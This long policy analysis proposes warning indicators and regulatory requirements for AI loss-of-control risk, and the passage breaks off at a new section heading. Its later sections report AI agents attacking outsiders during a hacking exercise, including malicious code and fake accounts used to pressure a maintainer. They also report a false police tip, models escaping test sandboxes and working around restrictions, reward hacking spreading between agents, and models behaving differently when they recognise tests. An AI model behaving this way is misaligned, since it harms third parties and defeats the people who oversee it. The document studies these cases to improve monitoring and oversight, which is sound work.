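Tkeshelashvili and colleagues themselves identify three limits. Future capabilities may lead to loss of control in ways nobody has foreseen. By Level 4, the systems may already be in wide use. And AI systems act faster than people can respond, so there may be too little time to stop a problem after detecting it.

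The limits on timing and speed are good reasons to attach actions to Levels 2 and 3. They also favour some automatic precautions, such as software that halts an agent when it accesses a forbidden system, because even the hour that Patton's colleagues needed in an emergency could be much too slow.

No scale can fully account for unforeseen pathways, but the report mentions one pathway that its own indicators omit. It cites the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active loss of control, in which a system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. All seven indicators describe the behaviour of AI systems. If a company gradually stopped checking what its agents did, and the agents behaved normally, none of the indicators would appear. An analyst could add a simple indicator of passive loss of control, such as the share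 of important AI decisions that a person still reviews.

### Abilities that have to come first

Another approach is to look for signs before any incident has occurred. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024), a paper from Apollo Research, proposed tracking "precursory capabilities", smaller abilities that a dangerous one requires. In the paper's example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs to be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, which requires being able to hold them. The idea comes from event trees, diagrams that nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could develop.

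Pistillo and Stix arrange these abilities in zones that lead up to a "red line", the point at which a risk is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. They use scheming as an example. The early zones include a model's ability to reason about itself and to achieve goals. In the middle zones, the model can understand that people oversee it and that its goals differ from theirs. In the last zone, it can manipulate tests without anyone noticing.

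Pistillo and Stix want developers, which now choose their own thresholds, to agree on a common set of components and on how each leads to the next. They also want developers to tell a government AI institute as soon as internal tests find one of these components, instead of waiting until they release the model.

Precursory capabilities are necessary steps, like Patton's indicators, so the absence of one is stronger evidence of safety than its presence is of danger. Almost any useful AI agent can "achieve goals", for example, so finding that ability is not a cause for alarm. The warning comes from how few of the necessary capabilities are still missing and how quickly models are acquiring them.

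Developers already argue that a model is safe because it lacks a particular ability. miclchen, in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, calls this an "inability argument" and gives an example from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR found that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes. This "time horizon" is well below what automating AI research or surviving independently would require. Such arguments become harder to sustain as models improve, and they can also fail if testers don't bring out everything a model can do.

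The more serious weakness is that people may be wrong about which abilities are necessary. In 1973, Israeli analysts wrongly thought that Egypt could not go to war without long-range aircraft. An AI system that lacks a supposedly necessary skill might similarly get a person or another system to supply it. Pistillo and Stix hope to identify every possible precursor, which seems too ambitious, though they describe their scheming example as incomplete.

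Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) extended the idea from sharing information to triggering action. It suggested that developers use precursory capabilities as finer-grained tripwires in their safety frameworks. Standards bodies would eventually agree on the list, with the Frontier Model Forum leading. The largest developers' frameworks still rely mainly on broad levels of ability, although OpenAI's "leading indicator" for AI self-improvement is a similar idea.

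Precursory capabilities can give earlier warning than the institute's scale, because testers can find them in a model that has never misbehaved. But they show only what a model could do. An official would also need evidence about the model's behaviour to judge whether it is likely to do it.

### No doctrine and no past attacks

An analyst of loss of control can use only one of Grabo's three sources of indicators, logic, because there is no captured manual or earlier catastrophe to study. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote an American military definition in which an indicator reflects an adversary's intention or capability to adopt a course of action, but there may be no adversary in the case of AI, and an AI system may have no settled intention. Developers also replace their models every few months, so what analysts learn about one model may not hold for the next.

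The best approach is to deduce warning indicators from the steps that a particular harm requires. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) does this for companies that use AI to build better AI. Its pathways begin with three conditions: the developer uses the system for AI research, the system is highly capable, and the system has goals its developer did not intend and a tendency to scheme. Humans could lose control if the system passed those goals to its successors.

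A government could get fairly direct evidence on the first two conditions by asking how much research a company has handed over to AI and by testing what the system can do. The third is much harder to observe because a scheming system would, by definition, hide its intentions. The map leaves out pathways in which people carry out some of the steps, so a second map would be needed to cover those.

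Engineering offers a second way to choose indicators without relying on past attacks. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adapts a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts look for faults in how a controller makes decisions, in its understanding of the process it controls, and in its sensors, including delays. For AI agents, this suggests asking whether the people in charge receive accurate information soon enough to act on it. A growing gap between how much agents do per hour and how much their monitors can check would be a warning sign even if no agent had misbehaved.

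Engineers can analyse a reactor this way before it has ever had an accident, but they understand reactors much better than anyone understands the inside of a large AI model. The methods for AI are still immature. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing the risk of loss of control as a problem that still needs research.

AI analysts have one large advantage over Grabo, because researchers can put the same model in the same situation a hundred times and measure how often an indicator appears. War analysts could only guess at this, since nobody could rerun the summer of 1968 to see how often the same Soviet leaders would invade Czechoslovakia.

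They also need to know how often it appears in dangerous systems, and they have no confirmed examples of those. Researchers can instead train a model to deceive and check whether their methods detect or remove the deception. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that in one such test the deceptive behaviour survived safety training. Deception created this way may differ from deception that arises by itself, but it at least lets researchers see whether a method can fail.

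### Tests that a model may recognise

Warning analysts already have to allow for deception, such as Egypt's exercises in 1973. The problem is worse for AI because developers get much of their evidence from tests, and a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than in use. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. This was especially common in the situations most relevant to loss of control. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models' awareness of a test reduced their covert behaviour.

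Analysts should therefore give a clean result less weight than a bad one. Grabo treated troop counts as minimums, but analysts can't always safely do the same with the rate of misbehaviour in tests, because a model that mistakes a test for a game might misbehave more than it would in real work.

The best remedy is to collect evidence outside tests. Verma and Tkeshelashvili want companies to introduce models in stages, monitor them continuously and periodically reapprove their use. Anthropic's experience supports this. It added a 24-hour review before its staff could use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, but it found the most worrying behaviour only later, by monitoring internal use. However, evidence from real use arrives later than evidence from a test, when the model can already do some harm. Monitoring internal use is a reasonable compromise if the company limits what the model can access.

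Some indicators depend less on whether a model behaves naturally in a test. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest watching for unusual permission requests and unexpected network connections, which people can record during ordinary work. Apollo Research has argued that outside evaluators need deeper access to the models.

### Benchmarks that reach their ceiling

AI researchers often measure progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks given to successive models. A benchmark stops being useful as an indicator once the best models solve nearly everything in it. A rise from 40% to 80% is informative, but if the next two models score 97% and 98%, nobody can tell from the scores whether the second is slightly better or far more capable. Analysts who counted Soviet divisions at the border didn't have this problem, because the count could keep rising as more divisions arrived.

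Reaching the ceiling is informative because the company can then no longer cite the test as proof of what its model cannot do. Analysts then need a measure with a higher ceiling. METR's time horizon has no fixed upper limit, since testers can always add longer tasks. But longer tasks take more work to prepare. If a task takes a skilled person a month, someone has to spend about a month doing it just to establish the human time.

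Testers can make the switch to a harder benchmark less disruptive by preparing it before scores on the current one reach the maximum. If they run both on the same few models, they can see roughly how the old scores relate to the new ones. Without that overlap, each time models max out a benchmark, analysts lose the record of normal progress they need to recognise a sudden jump.

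## What would a complete requirement for one AI risk look like?

Benchmarks and incident counts help an official only when they bear on a decision the official has to make. Suppose an American AI company has just trained a model and wants to use it to help develop the next one. Companies already do this to some extent. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, if they go far enough they will arrive at a system that designs and develops its own successor, though Anthropic added that it was not there yet. The danger is that researchers would hand over most of the work before anyone outside the company noticed, and that each model would then build a stronger one faster than people could check it.

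The requirement below is an illustration. No government has issued it, and most of its numbers are invented. It copies the military chain from a commander's decision down to a drone crew's orders. It also assumes Congress has created a regulator with the power to delay a model's use, which Congress had not done by early December 2026.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the company may use its new model to help build the next one when a 60-day wait ends |
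| Question | If the company does so, will AI systems be running more than half of its AI experiments with little human direction within three months? |
| Decision-maker | The head of the regulator |
| Owner | A named official at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who must get the question answered |
| Deadline | Data 30 days after training ends, a written answer after 45 days, a decision after 60 |
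| Result that would change the decision | A 20% or greater chance that the answer is yes, or data still missing on day 30 |
| What happens then | The wait continues for another 30 days, up to three times; a longer ban needs a reasoned decision |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, unless the owner argues for renewing it |

An experiment has "little human direction" if an AI system chose it without a researcher's approval. The answer therefore depends on the company's practices as much as on the model's abilities. A model that could run a laboratory by itself is less worrying if researchers still approve its experiments, so the regulator could let it start work on that condition.

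The 20% is low because a short delay does little harm compared with losing control of the research. The deadlines come from working backwards. The head of the regulator gets about two weeks to hear the company's objections, and the analysts get two weeks to weigh the data. The requirement has an expiry date because people rarely remove old questions from a list unless they have to.

The owner would look for four indicators:

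| Indicator | Data to collect | Who holds it | What would point to yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better research judgement | Computing time the new model needs to match the previous model's results on secret research tasks | Outside testers with access to both models | A quarter of the time, or less |
| Less human approval | Share of last month's experiments that AI systems chose without a researcher's approval | The company, in its experiment logs | More than 50%, or a share that has doubled in three months |
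| Weaker checking | Out of 100 experiments picked at random, how many results a researcher can explain without AI help | Independent evaluators working inside the company | Fewer than 90 |
| Original ideas | Research methods that reviewers cannot find in any earlier work | The testers and the company's research managers | One that beats the best human attempt |

### Measuring a model's research judgement

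The indicator for research judgement depends on a recent kind of test. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well 20 models choose experiments and interpret the results. They wrote eight open-ended AI research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test may only describe experiments and read reports on them. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes the code and runs it on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours of elapsed time.

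Twenty-four human experts worked within the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments, and models are compared with the best human attempt on each problem. If that expert reached a score after 40 hours of computing and a model reaches it after 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, while GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

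A regulator shouldn't set a threshold on the multiplier. The 95% range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, a gap of nearly two doublings, so a fixed threshold could be wrong by about six months. Most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of test problems, which affects all the models in much the same way, so it is safer to compare two models on the same problems. The illustration therefore compares the new model with its predecessor.

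The choice of measure matters even more. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored each model's final result, ignoring the computing it had used, and found that this score has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. On a third measure, predicting how an experiment will turn out, they extrapolate that models will not close 90% of the gap to the best possible score until about October 2030. An official could be alarmed or fairly calm, depending on which trend they saw. Efficiency is probably the most relevant measure for a company with a fixed number of chips, because a more efficient model gets more research out of the same chips. But the final score is a better guide to how good the successor might be, and the testers can report it from the same runs.

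The test may overstate the models' research ability because each problem comes with a clear score to aim at, which real research seldom has. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The experiments also fit on one chip, and the models do not have to pick a problem worth solving. That last skill is hard to test because experts disagree about it. Anthropic built a set of 92 pairs of safety research proposals to see whether models prefer the ones that experienced researchers prefer, and estimated that human researchers would agree with the set's answers only 77% of the time.

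The test may also understate what the models can do. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and a human attempt cost $9,123, so the models might do much better with an equal budget.

That low price makes the day-30 deadline realistic. Six attempts at each of the eight problems would cost about $13,500 and take five days if run in parallel. The testers would have to deal with refusals, though, because Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both refused to work on one of the eight problems. A regulator would want to know what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, since the company could remove the refusal for its own staff.

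### Evidence from inside the company

The indicators for human approval and original ideas come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods published in April 2026 by RAND, an American research organisation. It lists five areas for governments to track: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, economic effects, spending on computing, and abilities that matter for national security. For the automation of research, it suggests tracking the share of research and engineering tasks that AI substantially automates and what AI contributes to new research directions. The other four areas are worth following, but they would not determine what the head of the regulator should do on day 60.

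The RAND researchers also gave 50% automation as an example of a result that should make planners rethink how soon they expect very capable AI to arrive. The illustration uses that number for a different purpose. A company could cross 50% without danger if the automated work was routine, which is one reason to count experiments that AI chose rather than tasks it performed.

Who directs the research also affects how fast it could go. Jaffe and Sherburn applied their efficiency trend to an economic model of AI research. If AI directed every experiment and the company spent nothing on human researchers, progress became self-sustaining under most of the model's assumptions. If a third of the research budget still went to people, progress became self-sustaining under about half of the assumptions at best, and under none once experiments took up more than about 30% of spending. They call this a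 naive extrapolation, but it still suggests that a falling human share of the budget is a warning sign in its own right.

Companies have published some figures of this kind. Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The head of the regulator could not use this figure, because the volume of code doesn't show who decided what to build. Experiment logs would be more useful. The RAND researchers expect companies to be reluctant to develop or share such measures unless their competitors do the same, so the regulator might have to require the logs from all companies at once.

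The 60-day wait leaves a gap in the evidence. The company is not allowed to use the new model for this research during that time, so its logs cover only the previous model. Analysts would have to combine those logs with test results from the new model. If the previous model chose 30% of experiments without approval, and the new one needs a quarter of the computing time to do as well, analysts could reasonably expect researchers to let it choose more, but they would have no formula for calculating exactly how many more.

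Approval can also become a formality, which is why the illustration includes a question about whether researchers can explain the results. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much a result varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A company that relied on such a model to interpret results might build on findings that were partly due to chance.

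A sample of 100 experiments is small. If researchers could explain 90% of all results, they would usually explain between 84 and 96 of the sampled ones. A count of 89 is therefore a reason to draw a bigger sample, while a count of 70 would be strong evidence that the true share is below 90%.

Original ideas should get the least weight. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to sort 540 of the models' chosen solutions by novelty and found none with a component missing from the published literature. They also found none in about 1,600 more experiments from the most successful runs. But the human experts' solutions had no new components either, possibly because the problems don't reward invention within 40 hours of computing. The absence of new methods therefore does little to show that models still lag behind people, though a new method would be informative if one appeared.

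### How often to ask

A quantity that doubles every three months doubles between quarterly reviews and grows sixteenfold between annual reviews. The table applies the same arithmetic to several intervals. The range comes from the doubling time, which could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 months.

| Time between reviews | Growth in research efficiency | Range | Growth in final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times | 1.1 to 1.2 | 1.02 times |
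| 60 days | 1.6 times | 1.3 to 2.2 | 1.1 times |
| Three months | 2 times | 1.5 to 3.4 | 1.15 times |
| Six months | 4 times | 2.3 to 11.5 | 1.3 times |
| One year | 16 times | 5.3 to 133 | 1.8 times |

Sixteenfold growth would mean that the best model needed a sixteenth of the computing time to solve this kind of problem equally well, not that AI was advancing sixteen times as fast. The trend began in December 2025, less than a year before the study came out in October 2026. The range for one year is also so wide that 16 is only a rough guide.

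Even at the slow end of the range, a fivefold change in a year is enough to make the last annual review's answer useless. At the central estimate, there would be a 256-fold increase over the two-year timetable that President Biden set for the highest American intelligence priorities. Under the national framework that Anthropic proposed in June, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder. The best models could become about four times as efficient between reports.

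More frequent reviews help, but a fixed calendar doesn't suit this decision. Suppose the regulator reviewed the company every three months and each new model had to wait 60 days. If companies finished training at random times, about a third of models would complete the wait without a review. With a wait of 14 days, about 85% would. The illustration therefore starts the clock when training ends. It uses a calendar date only for the expiry, by which time a question written in January would be about one doubling out of date.

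### A wait of 14, 60 or 90 days

The 60 days come from the lower end of a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In June he called for mandatory testing for automated research and three other risks (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and independent evaluators inside companies. The law would also set a speed limit on AI that improves AI and pace frontier AI development more generally.

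The speed limit is a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. Amodei suggested that the law set it at 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). He promised that Anthropic itself would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. He called this an experiment, and the wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

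In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that the inadequacy of this offer "very nearly makes me speechless". He supposed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models would follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add between a year and a year and a half. The longer delay is more serious but still far short of the full stop Häggström wants.

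Both totals probably overstate how much research slows, because the company can keep using its previous model during the wait. If the new model is twice as efficient, the company goes without that improvement for two or three months, but its researchers keep working. The wait therefore harms the company less than its length suggests, and a regulator could extend it without doing great damage.

A wait is useful mainly because it gives people time to learn more. In 14 days, outside testers could finish their runs, but the company would have to produce its logs almost at once and nobody would have time to assess them. A 60-day wait fits the illustration's timetable with no time to spare, and a 90-day wait would leave an extra month to deal with a disputed result.

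Anthropic's promise has a gap because the company judges for itself which models advance the "frontier". A developer could avoid the wait by making a series of small updates, none of which seemed to call for one. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through the wait, so that small gains would add up.

Some people think that any wait that begins after training is too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 ways this could happen and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse. One of the five is that someone creates a model that can automate enough AI research to produce something catastrophically dangerous. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running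 it takes only a few. The company will also have saved many copies during training, and nobody knows how it could prove to an outsider that it has deleted them all. Barnett therefore wants governments to know about such a model before anyone trains it.

The argument is strongest for rival countries, each of which would need proof that the other wasn't secretly running the model. An American regulator with evaluators inside an American company could manage with less, for example by monitoring what the company's chips are doing. But the argument is still a reason to add a companion question to the illustration, with a deadline before training starts: "Is the next model likely to be able to run most of the company's AI experiments?" The model wouldn't exist yet, so the answer would have to be a forecast based on trends like TasteVal's. A company can act on such a forecast. Parekh notes that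 Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports the delay.

### Should a yes stop the work automatically?

Under a tripwire, the head of the regulator would have no decision to make. If the answer was yes, the company would have to keep the new model away from its research until it had put agreed safeguards in place.

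Karnofsky (2024) made an early public case for this approach in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published that December by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He proposed commitments of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if they are not. In his view, a good tripwire should rest on a plausible account of a very large harm. The ability should be one that might appear fairly soon and is described clearly enough to guide a test. The safeguards should be hard to build, because a company can adopt easy ones straight away.

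One of his six tripwires was AI that could do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at a similar cost, or that dramatically sped up progress compared with 2022 to 2024. The best teams at the time had at most a few hundred people each. He wrote that AI able to do their work could be like adding hundreds of thousands more researchers.

Karnofsky's main argument is that a company has to start preparing before it knows it needs to, because protecting a model from theft by a foreign government may take years. A commitment gives the company a reason to start and lets it continue its other work until the tripwire is crossed. He also suggests designing the hardest test that anyone could practically run. If a model passes that test, no further test can settle the matter, and people should assume the danger may be real and act on it.

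The RAND researchers would use their indicators to organise regular assessments and give people a common vocabulary, but they advise against presenting them as "trip wires". They point out that AI has passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that people expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They also think that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people will dispute what a result means, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

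The history of ignored milestones is weaker evidence than it seems, because governments had mostly not promised to act when AI passed an exam. But it does show how easy it is to pick the wrong milestone. In 2024, someone might sensibly have chosen "AI designs experiments more efficiently than the best human expert" as a tripwire. Opus 5.5 has now crossed it on TasteVal's problems. A rule tied to that tripwire would have automatically halted work at a large company because of results on eight small problems that each fit on one chip, even though Anthropic judged in November that a newer model still fell short of the company's threshold for automated research.

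Tripwires also depend on people keeping their promises. Anthropic has already dropped its promise to pause and rewritten its threshold for automated research. Those changes may have been reasonable, but a company that can rewrite a commitment when it becomes inconvenient still controls the decision. A law would be harder to rewrite, which would make the commitment firmer but would also make a wrong threshold harder to correct.

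The two sides are closer than the word "tripwire" suggests. The RAND researchers also recommend concrete triggers, as long as the trigger starts a reassessment. When Karnofsky discusses persuasion, another of his six areas, he says crossing the tripwire could lead to a more intensive review of the model. They differ mostly over whether crossing a tripwire should lead to any burdensome measures before someone has assessed the situation.

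Barnett's work makes that harder to answer. He argues that there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return, and that governments may recognise that point only once they have passed it. If he is right, spending months debating what a result means is dangerous, but a tripwire could also be set past that point. He concludes that governments should act early without waiting for clear signs. That is consistent with his argument, but it gives a regulator no way to tell which models are safe to approve.

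The best compromise is probably to make the minor, reversible step automatic and leave the more disruptive one to a person. In the illustration, a worrying answer automatically extends the wait by 30 days. Someone who wants to block the model for longer must give reasons, which the company can dispute. Missing data extends the wait just as a worrying answer does, so the company gains nothing by being slow. The limit of three extensions protects the company from an official who would rather keep delaying than decide.

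A weak point here is that the 20% is a judgement, so an analyst under pressure could write 19%. The automatic extension is more dependable when it rests on something people can check, such as whether the logs arrived or how many experiments had a researcher's approval.

### What Congress might allow

According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before the US Congress or in draft on 4 December 2026. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. The regulator in the illustration could therefore exist under any of them, but they differ in how well they fit this decision.

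Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That decision is clear and has an obvious deadline, but it could come too late here, because a company can use a model to build its successor for months without releasing it. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a written requirement might be especially useful under that bill. Without one, officials would have to decide case by case how much danger justifies a block.

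The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, fits best. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could read experiment logs and ask researchers to explain results. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could include a waiting period like Amodei's.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. Amodei similarly argues that the rules Congress sets should mainly be a floor, and that complying with them should not protect a company from being sued (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz agrees on both points. If federal rules were a floor, a state could ask for a company's logs even if the federal government did not.

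Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. If TasteVal's trend lasted that long, which is far from certain, the best models would be 64 times as efficient at this kind of research, and any threshold Congress wrote into the bill today would be badly out of date. It would be safer for the law to set the parts that go out of date slowly, such as the waiting period, the duty to hand over logs and the name of the owner, and to let the regulator revise the numbers each quarter.

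Some of the data could be available sooner. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and Amodei writes that a White House accord has encouraged other companies to do the same. If the company agreed, those evaluators could draw the sample of 100 experiments during Anthropic's next 14-day wait.

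## How can monitoring catch AI surprises that nobody asked about?

A regulator who followed the requirement on automated research perfectly could still be surprised by a model that sends a false tip to the police or attacks a stranger's software project. Anthropic's models did both in July 2026. A surprise can happen because nobody thought of the question, because somebody asked it but got a poor answer, or because somebody ignored a good answer. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it helps to identify which one applies.

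### A British test that reached real people

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets AI agents hacking exercises on simulated networks. In late July 2026 it ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

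AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, when its general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody had been monitoring the exercise as it ran.

AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. So AISI had asked about this risk, but its answer was out of date. There had also been a recent warning sign on 21 July, when AISI reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. Cheating in an exercise is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but it showed that models were taking routes their testers had not intended.

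AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. On this point, it does seem that nobody had asked the question.

AISI's researchers then tried to find out whether the model had understood what it was doing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how they recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person. The more evidence they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. Even when its notes included an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would cause real harm.

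If an evaluator had only asked the model whether it would be wrong to attack the maintainer, the model would therefore have answered correctly, but its answer would not have predicted its behaviour. The simulation may have affected the results, and the researchers excluded a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, from this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often.

AISI took two months to turn the surprise into a regular test that testers can run on every new model. The test has 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack outsiders. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked them more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

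### The tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October Anthropic described a milder group of surprises in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

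In one case that Fortune reported, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

No list of dangerous capabilities would have covered this, because filling in a web form is an ordinary skill. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so anyone watching only the most capable models would have given it little attention. The police had the tip but no obvious reason to suspect an AI. Anthropic presumably had a record of what the model did, but nobody had looked through it for this kind of mistake.

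In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic had already admitted to a gap in its monitoring. It had expanded monitoring of the agents its staff used for work but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. For most evaluations, it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It was writing about more serious incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection.

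All three explanations partly apply to those break-ins. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real, so a question was missing. It had seen models reason their way past evidence and take reckless actions, and had published examples, but underestimated how serious the consequences could be. It also found that an automated monitor had correctly flagged some flawed training tasks, but human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that such tasks, which reward cheating, contributed to the incidents.

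Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in this summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring. Better monitoring would have shortened the delays, but it would not have caught everything. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the worst of its own cases, those that read the model's reasoning after the event missed it because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened did better.

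### Agents that copied a teammate

The third surprise came from an experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Among agents working alone, 7% broke this rule, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked "accepted".

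Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who then saw the rejected work also cheated. Small details of the set-up also mattered. When Vaid told agents working alone that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated when agents were in a team with an empty record and were not told this.

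A tester who asked how often this model cheats would have reported 7%. That figure is accurate for an agent working alone, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. Most safety tests did not check how often agents cheat in teams, although a few other researchers had begun to study this in 2026.

The result is limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Cheating also varied by model and problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next. A tester who used only Opus 5.5, or only the second problem, would have found no cheating.

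### Looking without a question

The simplest protection against a narrow list of requirements is to spend some effort on things outside it. An agency could, for example, reserve a tenth of its staff time for reading material unrelated to any current requirement. AISI's security alert supports this, because the monitoring that caught Mythos 5 had nothing to do with measuring the model's abilities.

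Reading records at random works well for common problems and badly for rare ones. A random sample of 20 of AISI's 122 runs would have had about an 85% chance of including at least one of the ten bad ones. Anthropic's break-ins were far rarer. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents across six runs. A random sample of 1% would have had about a 6% chance of including any of those six runs.

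To find rare problems, people need a machine to search everything, and they have to tell it what to look for. Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August, seven months after it happened. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass selected. Reading those at one a minute without a break would take a person more than 17 years. The search found nothing else as severe. That is reassuring about break-ins, but searching for internet access doesn't help find misbehaviour that happens offline.

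Noticing oddities can also help without a large search. In February, Anthropic saw that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It took this as a sign that the model was learning to please its graders, and went back to a copy from three days earlier, a small loss of training time for a leading developer.

Undirected work usually produces nothing, so a manager with overdue requests will be tempted to reassign the time set aside for it. Israel's signals unit gave up a dull source for much the same reason before the Hamas attack. Someone senior has to protect the time for undirected work, and should expect to defend it in years when the work turns up nothing.

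### Tests without a score

Most evaluations measure one ability. In an open-ended test, people give a model a task and some freedom, then study what it does. AISI's exercise was partly open-ended because the agents could use the real internet. This freedom exposed the behaviour, but it also put strangers at risk.

After the summer, testers took much of that freedom away. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. These were the right decisions, since a government test should not deceive members of the public, but they also make tests less likely to reveal how models behave on the real internet. Simulations can provide some of that evidence, as long as models do not recognise them.

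Vaid's experiments suggest that testers could explore more safely by keeping the task the same and changing its setting. They could run an ordinary evaluation with one agent and with several, with and without a record of earlier work, and with a rule stated in different places. Each variation multiplies the number of runs, and most variations will make no difference. The results are also harder to compare across models than a single score. It seems sensible to use open-ended tests to find new questions and conventional ones to track the answers.

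### Reports that fit no category

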